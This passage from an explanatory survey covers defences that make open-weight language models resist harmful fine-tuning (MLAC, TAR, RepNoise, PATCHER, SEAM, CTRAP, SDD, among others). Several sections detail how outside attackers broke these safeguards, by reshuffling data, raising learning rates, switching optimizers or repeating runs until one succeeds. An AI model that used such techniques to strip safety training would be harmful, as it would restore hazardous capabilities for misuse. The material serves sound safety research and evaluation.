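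$$(I - \alpha H_0)(I - \alpha H_1)\cdots(I - \alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_h(\theta_K),$$

where $H_k$ is the curvature of the harmful loss after $k$ steps. Each factor accounts for the way a small change in the weights alters the next step. Finn and colleagues call this a gradient through a gradient. It requires extra computation, so they also tested a shortcut that drops the curvature factors. In the toy model, the shortcut gives a gradient with the right direction and half the size, but in a large network even the direction may be off.

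The table also shows that a short simulation can make a block look stronger than it is. With a starting value of 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.500 to 0.495 in the first step, so a defender who simulated only that step would think the task was almost completely blocked. But the adversary has learned the task eight steps later.

### The experiment with biographies

Henderson and colleagues used BERT-tiny, a very small model from Google's BERT family, which analyses text instead of writing it. Turc, Chang and colleagues built BERT-tiny for *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019). It has two layers and 4.4 million weights, compared with 12 layers and 110 million for the standard BERT-base. Llama-2-7B is about 1,600 times as large as BERT-tiny.

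The data came from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of gender bias in automated hiring that collected 397,340 online biographies. Each biography has labels for the subject's gender and occupation (one of 28). Henderson and colleagues chose predicting profession as the desired task and predicting gender as the blocked one. They saw the experiment mainly as a demonstration, but noted that a government could use similar classifiers to identify members of a persecuted group.

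Gender was too easy to learn from the original biographies. A randomly initialised model reached over 90 per cent accuracy with ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage that a defence could remove. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the task harder. They then ran MLAC for 50,000 rounds of 16 inner steps each, a total of 800,000 simulated fine-tuning steps, which was manageable only because the model is so small.

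After the defence was in place, a new adversary used 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies to try to train the model to predict gender. A search program made 50 attempts, varying the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum number of steps and which layers to freeze. The researchers repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples of data. They let the adversary choose its settings using the full evaluation set, which favours the attack because someone with only 20 examples could not tune a model so well.

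They compared MLAC with four alternatives:

- a randomly initialised model, which serves as the yardstick for training from scratch;
- ordinary BERT-tiny;
- BERT-tiny after normal fine-tuning on professions;
- BERT-tiny after adversarial censoring, a simpler defence.

Edwards and Storkey (2015) developed adversarial censoring in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* to keep sensitive information out of a model's internal representations. An adversary is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation, while the network that produces the representation is trained to make the adversary fail. The adversary never fine-tunes that network, so the method is equivalent to MLAC with no inner steps and no rescaling.

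At all four dataset sizes, the MLAC model was almost no better than random weights as a starting point for learning gender. Adversarial censoring had no apparent effect on the adversary's accuracy after fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues plot these accuracies on a scale from 55 to 80 per cent, so pretraining improved accuracy by at most about 25 points in this experiment.

The number of inner steps made a large difference. Of the three settings tried (0, 4 and 16), 16 steps were enough for near-random performance even though the real adversary could take up to 1,000. It is encouraging that the defence held for about 60 times as many steps as were used in training. Rescaling the adversary's outputs helped only slightly. The blocked model also classified professions better than BERT-tiny did after fine-tuning on a few examples, which is unsurprising because MLAC had trained it directly on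 that task.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had already found, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, that adversarial censoring can look much more effective during training than it is. They used it to hide the race, gender or age of Twitter users. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing. But a new classifier trained on the finished representations recovered the attributes with 56 to 63 per cent accuracy. In one case the new classifier had the same design and data as the adversary and still scored 56 per cent against the adversary's 49. Censoring had removed some of the information, but the adversary in training could no longer detect the rest. Henderson and colleagues avoided relying on the training adversary by testing MLAC with a newly trained one.

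### How far the result goes

Profession and gender are correlated in this dataset, so no change to the weights can completely block gender prediction in a model that still identifies professions well. Only 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data are women, for example, so anyone who recognises a surgeon's biography can guess "man" and usually be right. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that occupation alone predicts gender in these biographies with about 62 per cent accuracy.

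Gender can be predicted from more than occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles and balanced the numbers of men and women within each occupation, but their classifiers still identified gender with 65.5 to 68.2 per cent accuracy. These classifiers had 42,000 training examples, far more than the 200 that the adversary had in the MLAC experiment. The overlap between gender and occupation makes the defender's job harder, so the blocked model's closeness in performance to a model with random weights counts in MLAC's favour. The overlap also means that the model with random weights was itself some way above pure guessing, at least for the larger samples.

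A more serious gap is that the experiment measured how much harder harmful fine-tuning became, but not how hard it became to adapt the model to other, harmless tasks. MLAC actively preserved only profession classification, so the model might have lost most of what it learned in pretraining. It would then have been as bad as a randomly initialised model at learning to identify gender, but also at learning to recognise spam or sort news stories. Fine-tuning it on an unrelated harmless task would have distinguished selective blocking from general damage.

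The harmful task was also unusually convenient for a defender, with clearer limits than a language model's harmful answers have. It has two labels, a known accuracy for random guessing and a large supply of examples, and the attackers drew their examples from the same dataset as the defence.

Henderson and colleagues named most of these limits themselves. They listed four directions for future work:

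- applying the method to larger models;
- testing whether blocking carries over to related datasets that the defence has not seen;
- using stronger adversaries, including ones that train adapters;
- checking that the model remains easy to fine-tune for desired tasks.

Henderson also called the setting "constrained" and the research area "extremely nascent" in *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?*, a 2023 article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

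Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted MLAC to larger language models that generate text and used it to suppress hazardous knowledge. At first, training diverged under a wide range of settings. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so it has no upper limit, and a defender rewarded for raising it can keep doing so indefinitely. The researchers capped the loss at that of a model that gives every token in its vocabulary equal probability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the cap is about 11.76.

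The capped version trained successfully but gave uneven protection. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The attack figures are averages over many fine-tuning runs.

| Blocked subject | Hazardous knowledge before attacks | Hazardous knowledge after attacks | General knowledge before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 31.2% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
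| Chemical security | 29.9% | 33.6% | 47.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 26.6% | 35.1% | 36.0% |

In biosecurity, the attackers raised the model's score from near chance to about half the questions right. The defence resisted the attacks better in chemistry, but Tamirisa and colleagues considered the loss of general knowledge too great in all three subjects.

They traced part of the problem to the loss that MLAC maximises. In their experiments with a capped version of it, the model learned to make the simulated adversary's loss explode during the first few steps, while the loss at later steps stayed low. High losses in the early steps can greatly raise the average over all the steps, even if the adversary soon recovers. Their method, TAR, instead maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are.

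## Training against simulated attacks in larger models (TAR), and what outside tests found

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) applies MLAC's approach to a language model about 1,800 times as large as BERT-tiny. In tests by its developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, most attacks of 500 fine-tuning steps failed to restore the hazardous knowledge that TAR suppresses. Outside researchers later broke both TAR and RepNoise, another defence from 2024, with small changes to the same kinds of attack. A newer method, PATCHER, simulates longer attacks more efficiently, but it loses much of its effect when the attacker raises the learning rate.

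### The two stages of TAR

TAR starts with a safeguard that does not have to withstand fine-tuning. To suppress hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to align its activations on hazardous text with a fixed random vector for each token. This alone cut the model's score on biosecurity questions to 27.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then raised the score to 61.6 per cent on average.

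The second stage trains the model against simulated attacks. It runs for 750 rounds, each with three steps.

1. The algorithm picks a simulated attack and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. The attacks differ in their data and use one of two learning rates, 0.00002 or 0.00004.
2. At several points along this run, it measures how well the safeguard has survived, using hazardous text that the attack did not train on. One run therefore serves as a whole set of attacks of different lengths.
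3. It changes the original weights to strengthen the safeguard at those points and to preserve the model's performance on harmless text.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{r}\, L_{r}(\theta),$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the set of weights after a simulated attack and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over attacks. The tamper-resistance loss, $L_{TR}$, is low when the safeguard has survived. The retain loss, $L_r$, combines the model's ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing its internal activations on that text. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance. Like MLAC's objective, this one gives the model no credit for being able to learn a new task.

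MLAC computes its gradient by working back through every simulated step, which takes too much compute for a model with billions of weights. TAR uses the shortcut that drops the curvature factors. If an attack moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$, TAR calculates the gradient of $L_{TR}$ at $\theta + \delta$ and applies it at $\theta$, as if $\delta$ would stay the same when $\theta$ changes. This gradient can therefore train the model to be safer after a given displacement, but it doesn't directly train the model to make the attacker's steps smaller or change their direction.

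### Why TAR maximises entropy

The shortcut may explain why the capped version of MLAC's loss protected only the first few simulated steps. From weights $\theta_k$, an attack step subtracts a multiple of the gradient $\nabla L_h(\theta_k)$, where $L_h$ is the loss on harmful data. To maximise $L_h$ at that point, the defender adds a multiple of the same gradient to the starting weights, apart from differences between batches of data. This only moves the starting point back along the attacker's path, so the attacker begins with a higher loss and retraces the path in a few extra steps.

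The defender can target entropy instead of the usual loss, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, whereas entropy depends on how the model spreads probability over all tokens. Suppose a model choosing among four tokens gives 97 per cent to a wrong one and 1 per cent to each of the others. Its cross-entropy is high, at 4.6, but its entropy is only 0.17. If it gave each token 25 per cent, both measures would be 1.39, the highest entropy possible with four tokens. Making the model confidently wrong therefore doesn't raise its entropy to a high level, and an update that raises entropy is no longer simply an attack step in reverse.

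Tamirisa and colleagues say they aim to keep the attacker's loss high throughout an attack, not just at the start. Their evidence that entropy does this is experimental. By the end of TAR's training, entropy was high at every step of the simulated attacks. In a separate 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7. The same attack succeeded in fewer than 20 steps against LLMU, which suppresses knowledge without simulating attacks.

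The team trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase kept the real attacker's loss high for longer. As with MLAC, the protection could last for many times more steps than the simulated attack.

### The developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished models with 26 fine-tuning runs in biosecurity and 24 in each of two other subjects. They ran each attack for 500 steps with each of three random seeds. The attacks varied in data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and some trained adapters instead of the full model. The table compares TAR with the undefended model and with RMU, which suppresses knowledge without simulating attacks. Figures are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

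| Subject and model | General knowledge before attacks | Hazardous knowledge before attacks | Hazardous knowledge after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security, undefended | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemical security, RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
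| Cybersecurity, undefended | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR resisted attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. A developer can give up some resistance to keep more general knowledge. Cutting the weight on the tamper-resistance loss from 4 to 1 raised the biosecurity model's general knowledge score to 62.5 per cent, but it also raised its hazardous knowledge score after attacks to 39.9 per cent.

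The averages after attack probably make TAR look stronger than it is, because a real attacker would keep the best result and because two of the runs in each subject trained only on harmless text. The team also acknowledged that TAR's resistance varied against adapters and against some learning rates that its training had not included.

Protection depended heavily on which attacks the training had included. An early version of TAR was weak against an attack that alternated between harmless and hazardous text, which raised the biosecurity score to 58.7 per cent. After the team added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulations, the 500-step attack reached only 29.7 per cent. The team concluded that developers can patch particular weaknesses. This helps against known attacks, but an attacker needs to find only one unpatched weakness.

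TAR did less well at protecting refusals. Here, its tamper-resistance loss rewards the model for still preferring refusals to harmful answers after a simulated attack. After five real attacks, the defended model complied with 63.9 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5 per cent for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, the defended model complied with 31.4 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent for the original, and its conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, down from 8.1.

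The developers also tested harmless fine-tuning. They trained two defended models on economics texts and then gave them economics questions.

| Defended model | Economics, before and after training | Hazardous knowledge, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| TAR for biosecurity | 59.7% → 64.7% | 28.1% → 30.1% |
| TAR for chemical security | 58.6% → 62.8% | 28.4% → 27.5% |

Both models learned some economics without recovering much hazardous knowledge, which is what directional adaptation requires. But the team did not fine-tune an undefended model for comparison, so it's unclear whether TAR made economics harder to learn. TAR had also already reduced these models' general knowledge by about 12 points, so some of the improvement may be knowledge they regained.

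Economics is also far from the blocked subjects. Where TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low too. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that legitimate users could therefore get a poor model if their data overlapped with the blocked material. In biosecurity, that material included ordinary texts that a language model had classified as cell biology. A hospital or biology laboratory would be much more likely to have this problem than an economist.

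### RepNoise

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed RepNoise, a defence that tries to remove the information harmful fine-tuning would build on, without simulating an attack. The paper starts from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's internal representations of harmful material in place and only bypasses them, which would explain why a few steps of fine-tuning can bring harmful answers back.

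The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{s} + \alpha L_{noise} - \beta L_{h}.$$

The first term, $L_s$, is the loss on harmless examples and preserves the model's abilities. The last term raises the loss on harmful answers. The middle term pushes the model's activations on harmful text, layer by layer, toward random noise. If all harmful texts produced activations from the same noise distribution, the activations would carry no information about which text the model was processing, so later layers could not use them to produce a harmful answer.

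The RepNoise paper tests its method by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. A classifier scored the resulting models for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model reached 0.72 to 0.74, but the RepNoise model reached only 0.12 to 0.13. A version without the noise term reached 0.70 to 0.77, so raising the loss on harmful answers was not enough alone. After training on 351 examples of toxic text, the RepNoise model had toxicity scores of 0.07 or less, compared with 0.40 to 0.74 for the undefended model.

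RepNoise's developers adopted the four immunization conditions, including trainability, and report that RepNoise models can still learn harmless tasks. They also report that the models resist fine-tuning on kinds of harm left out of the defence's training, if these come from the same distribution as the harm it included.

Tamirisa and colleagues got a much worse result for RepNoise. After their five attacks on refusals, the RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B complied with 74.5 per cent of harmful requests, so it did not withstand them. That was slightly more than Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary safety training, but the two models are from different generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RepNoise.

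### Reruns with a different order of examples

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both defences using only the kinds of attack that the developers said the defences could resist. For RepNoise, they used the released model and the developers' code, data and settings. Their only change was to shuffle the harmful examples before training.

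The team ran the attack five times with different random seeds. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five RepNoise models was almost as harmful as the undefended model. When the team didn't shuffle the data, they reproduced the published result. In 1,000-step attacks from its developers' own list, TAR also failed with some random seeds but not others.

Such variation barely slows an attacker, who can repeat the run and keep the best model. If one run in five succeeds, ten independent runs have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). A defence that fails in one run out of five may therefore have a good average score, but an attacker needs only about five runs on average to break it.

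Qi, Wei and colleagues found that other ordinary changes could also alter the results drastically:

- using another implementation of the training program with the same settings;
- slightly changing the fine-tuning settings;
- slightly changing the format of the prompts in the test.

They also found that evaluations can easily miss a defence's side effects, and that models often keep supposedly unlearned knowledge in an easily recoverable form. They recommend that developers make only narrow claims about what a defence can resist, like the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

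Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, tracing the effect of shuffling to a software library that had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one. As a result, their tests had used only orders of examples that had already appeared in TAR's training. After they corrected the fault, protection lasted for 500 steps across five orders, but between 500 and 1,000 steps it varied. They had originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, which they reduced to hundreds in the revised paper.

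They also found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a significant amount of hazardous material. This had left the models vulnerable to certain prompts, but the weakness disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the models. The errors were ordinary ones that came to light only because of an outside test.

TAR did worse in a later test than even the revised paper reports. In the relearning experiments by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, the TAR model that resisted relearning at the lowest learning rate recovered its biological knowledge in 66 to 126 steps at higher rates. A RepNoise model also resisted relearning at the lowest rate but recovered in only 30 to 40 steps at the higher ones.

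An unfamiliar learning rate cannot explain all of TAR's failures here. The highest rate in this test was 0.00003, between the two rates used in TAR's simulated attacks, and the attacker still succeeded in 66 steps, about the length of one simulated attack. The teams used different versions of Llama 3, which may account for part of the gap between 66 steps and the 500 that Tamirisa and colleagues report.

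### Booster and AntiDote

Simulating 64 attack steps for every update of the defence is slow, and researchers have looked for cheaper simulations. Booster, which Tiansheng Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates only one. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, Booster penalises the fall in harmful loss that this step produces. For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the fall is approximately

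$$L_h(\theta) - L_h\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_h(\theta)\big) \approx \eta\, \lVert \nabla L_h(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

so the penalty favours starting weights where the slope of the harmful loss is gentle. A gentle slope at the start doesn't rule out a steep one further on, as in the two-weight model used to explain MLAC.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences, including Booster, against longer fine-tuning, and every defended model ended up more harmful than at release.

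AntiDote (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) varies the simulated attack instead of shortening it. A second network learns to generate harmful adapters, and the defended model learns to stay safe when they are attached. The two train in turns, so the attacks change as the defence improves. This could cover more attacks than a fixed list, but a real attacker is not limited to the adapters this network can generate. AntiDote was not among Zloczower and colleagues' six defences or in the comparison that accompanied PATCHER, so it is unclear how well it resists attacks relative to those methods.

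### Longer attacks at a lower cost: PATCHER

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates attacks of 300 steps. PATCHER saves time by using each attack for many updates of the defence. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and records the total displacement of the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

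$$\alpha L_{safe}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha) L_{safe}(\theta),$$

where $L_{safe}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and after the displacement. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps. TAR's 750 rounds contain at least 48,000 attack steps.

The researchers support this design with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient, relative to the size of the true gradient. For a simulated attack of $T_{train}$ steps and a real one of $T_{test}$ steps, the error is at most about

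$$\eta\big(M_h T_{test} + M_s G\,(T_{test} - T_{train})\big).$$

Here $M_h$ and $M_s$ are the maximum curvatures of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The second term disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one, which is the argument for longer simulations. Reusing $\delta$ adds only a term proportional to $\eta^2$.

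A longer simulation does not remove the first term, because that term comes from dropping the curvature factors. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a curvature of 100 and a real attack of 2,000 steps, the term is 2, so the error could be twice as large as the gradient. The bound would then provide no guarantee, although the method might still work. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments use AdamW.

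In the main experiment, the researchers attacked versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, by fine-tuning all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The language model Qwen3-Max judged the answers to three sets of harmful requests. On average, PATCHER reduced the share of harmful answers from 51.1 per cent with ordinary safety training to 20.9 per cent.

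That improvement depends on which model judges the answers. The researchers repeated the evaluation with four other models as judges, and the table gives the average share of answers that each classified as harmful.

| Judge | Ordinary safety training | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 38.2% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 35.1% | 15.7% |
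| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 24.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 27.6% | 11.5% |

PATCHER did best under every judge, but it cut harmful answers by 59 per cent according to Qwen3-Max and by only 22 to 27 per cent according to the others. A student who labelled 650 answers by hand agreed with Qwen3-Max on most of the harmful ones, but this doesn't show which judge most accurately measured the difference between the methods.

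TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training in this experiment, with 88.1 per cent harmful answers. This may be weak evidence about TAR, because the PATCHER researchers trained their own version with a weight of 4 on the tamper-resistance loss, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues had used 0.1 for refusals. For Llama-3-8B, the PATCHER researchers used the TAR developers' released model, which gave harmful answers 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for ordinary safety training and 46.0 per cent for PATCHER.

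The researchers then changed the attack on the smaller model in ways PATCHER's training had not covered. The figures are again averages over the three sets of requests, with Qwen3-Max as the judge.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful examples from an unfamiliar dataset (Toxic-DPO) | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| Learning rate twice as high | 57.3% | 44.7% |
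| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Another optimizer (RMSProp) | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Training on preferences between answers, then on examples | 46.8% | 44.6% |

PATCHER kept some advantage in each of these tests, but doubling the learning rate removed more than half of it. Under a second version of the preference attack, it did slightly worse than ordinary safety training (42.1 per cent against 40.7). The researchers suggest adding more learning rates, optimizers and training objectives to the simulated attacks, much as TAR's developers patched their own defence.

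Most of the training examples in these attacks were mathematics problems, so the same runs also measured how well the models could learn a harmless task. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the PATCHER model reached 29.6 per cent accuracy in mathematics, and they report that the defence preserved its ability to learn the subject. The defences differed more when the researchers used adapters. The table gives results for the smaller of two adapter sizes, including those for Vaccine, an older defence that trains a model to keep refusing when its activations are disturbed.

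| Defence | Low learning rate: mathematics / harmful answers | High learning rate: mathematics / harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 16.0% / 1.3% | 9.0% / 67.5% |
| Vaccine | 29.1% / 16.5% | 22.1% / 78.7% |
| Booster | 8.0% / 0.4% | 2.4% / 62.7% |
| PATCHER | 16.6% / 0.7% | 19.1% / 61.0% |

At the low learning rate, the models that learned less mathematics also became less harmful, so much of the apparent resistance may be resistance to training of any kind. Booster had a low rate of harmful answers, but its mathematics accuracy was half that of ordinary safety training. At the high learning rate, PATCHER had about twice the mathematics accuracy of ordinary safety training and gave slightly fewer harmful answers. That is a small step toward directional adaptation, but the attacked model still gave harmful answers 61 per cent of the time.

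## Making harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's other abilities

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and competent. TAR, RepNoise and PATCHER are designed to stop fine-tuning from making a model harmful. Some newer defences are instead designed to make the model incompetent if fine-tuning makes it harmful. Zloczower and colleagues call this strategy self-destruction, using the term more broadly than Henderson and colleagues intended.

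Harmful fine-tuning can ruin an undefended model too. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful result without limiting the loss of ability, full fine-tuning on harmful data lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test by about 41 percentage points. A collapse is therefore evidence for a defence only if an undefended copy keeps its abilities under the same attack.

### SEAM: opposing gradients

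Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced SEAM, a defence that makes the gradient on harmful data, $g_h$, point against the gradient on harmless data, $g_b$. Its coupling term is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$L_{sd}(\theta) = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h \rVert \, \lVert g_b \rVert}.$$

Training pushes this number down toward $-1$, where the gradients are exactly opposed.

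Take a model with two weights, where $g_h = (1, 2)$ and $g_b = (1, -2)$. The cosine is $-0.6$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights by $-0.1\,g_h = (-0.1, -0.2)$. To find how much a small step changes a loss, multiply it by that loss's gradient, entry by entry, and add the results:

- The harmful loss changes by $1(-0.1) + 2(-0.2) = -0.5$.
- The harmless loss changes by $1(-0.1) - 2(-0.2) = +0.3$.

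The attacker makes progress, but the model gets worse at everything else. Because the coupling works in both directions, a step on harmless data lowers the harmless loss by 0.5 and raises the harmful loss by 0.3, so legitimate fine-tuning should move the model away from harmful behaviour.

SEAM's full objective has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without the refusal term, the defence itself left the model performing little better than guessing.

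Lowering the cosine requires knowing how each gradient changes as the weights move, which depends on the curvature $H$. The full curvature matrix of a large model is far too big to compute, but SEAM needs only its product with a direction $v$. Wang and colleagues estimate this by moving the weights slightly and computing the gradient again:

$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

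They set $\epsilon$ to 0.001. Larger values make the estimate less accurate, and much smaller ones make it numerically unstable.

They trained the defence into the chat version of Llama-2-7B for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it for 250 steps on 1,000 other harmful examples from the same dataset. A classifier scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ability is the average score on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would get roughly 25 per cent. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

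| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness / ability | SEAM: harmfulness / ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 / 51.6 | 5.0 / 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 / 51.7 | 2.6 / 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 / 50.6 | 3.1 / 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 / 49.7 | 5.5 / 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 0.2 / 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 / 50.2 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

At the lower learning rates, the SEAM model lost some ability but mostly kept refusing. At the two highest rates, it wrote strings of disconnected words. The undefended model kept its ability at every rate, so the attack alone does not explain the collapse. The coupling term seems responsible. When Wang and colleagues reduced its weight to a hundredth of the usual value, the attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 produced a harmfulness score of 67.5 and left the ability score at 47.3.

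In the SEAM evaluation, a model counts as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. None of the 11 fine-tuning attacks in the main Llama-2 series compromised the model, including attacks with 10,000 examples and attacks that trained adapters. Two attacks on newer models succeeded. One left Llama-3.2-3B with a harmfulness of 17.5 and an ability of 40.4, and the other left Llama-3.1-8B at 12.6 and 35.5. Both harmfulness scores are still far below the score of about 78 that the undefended versions reached. SEAM also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average ability from 61.5 to 55.2 before any attack.

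The defence mostly worked against unfamiliar kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues trained it on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with seven others. The weakest attack narrowly passed their threshold, scoring 11.7 for harmfulness and 49.7 for ability, while stronger ones scored 1.5 or less.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the SEAM model could still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks. It did about as well as the undefended model on classifying news stories (89.7 per cent against 90.0), medical questions (51.8 against 51.2) and school mathematics (17.3 against 18.8). These accuracies were measured at the end of fine-tuning, so the SEAM model may have needed more steps to reach them.

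### CTRAP: collapse after one simulated step

CTRAP, by Biao Yi, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, uses a simulated attack, as TAR does, but trains for the opposite outcome. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the defence simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to respond to ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L_{align}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{collapse}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_h(\theta)\big).$$

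$L_{align}$ keeps the released model safe and useful. $L_{collapse}$ is low when the model after the simulated step gives the error token.

CTRAP and SEAM are more similar than they look. After one small fine-tuning step on harmful data, the loss on harmless data is about $L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_h$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the losses on harmful and harmless data. The step therefore raises the harmless loss only if the two gradients oppose each other. To make a small harmful step damage ordinary dialogue, CTRAP has to create some of the opposition that SEAM trains for directly.

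CTRAP also specifies how the model should fail, which gives training a definite target. By contrast, Tamirisa and colleagues' first version of MLAC diverged because its loss had no limit.

CTRAP's objective simulates only one step of fine-tuning, but a real attack may take thousands. In an outside test of CTRAP on the open-weight model Zephyr-7B, an attack raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ability fell only from 57.4 to 50.1 per cent. The attack used only harmful examples, so the test did not measure how well a CTRAP model learns legitimate tasks.

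### SDD: fluent but irrelevant answers

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, tried to get a similar effect by changing only the training data. They paired about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions, so a request for help with cyberbullying might be paired with a short biography of J. K. Rowling. They used a similarity check to remove pairs whose answers might happen to help. Ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests.

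To make the model harmful, an attacker has to raise the probability of a harmful answer to each request. Probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of the irrelevant answer must fall. That answer is good general writing, so Chen and colleagues expect that suppressing it will damage the model's ability to write well about anything.

The last step of this argument is doubtful. A model could learn not to respond to a weapon request with a biography and still write a biography when a user asks for one. Chen and colleagues support the step with a theorem about a simplified model, but the theorem shows only that general ability falls in some settings.

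In their experiments, though, ability did fall. They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples and measured the share of answers that received the maximum harmfulness score of 5. The undefended model's rate rose from 0.3 per cent to 80.0 per cent after 100 examples, while the SDD model's rate stayed at zero in all three attacks. SDD was less effective on the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. After 100 examples, the rate was 18.1 per cent with SDD and 43.3 per cent without it.

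Chen and colleagues acknowledge that answers can still be harmful when the rate is zero. Before any attack, the SDD chat model's answers had an average harmfulness of 2.14 out of 5, compared with 1.06 for the original model. The table shows what happened to the SDD model's general abilities.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | General knowledge | Elementary science |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 33.4% |
| With SDD | 47.0% | 33.0% |
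| With SDD, after harmless fine-tuning | 49.1% | 35.0% |
| With SDD, after harmful fine-tuning | 29.3% | 13.8% |

This comparison doesn't include an undefended model given the same harmful fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the loss SDD caused and how much the attack would have caused anyway. The scores show that existing abilities survived harmless fine-tuning on general chat data, but they don't measure whether an SDD model learns a new task as quickly as the original. SDD was also one of the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues saw erode under longer fine-tuning.

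### Repairing the damage during an attack

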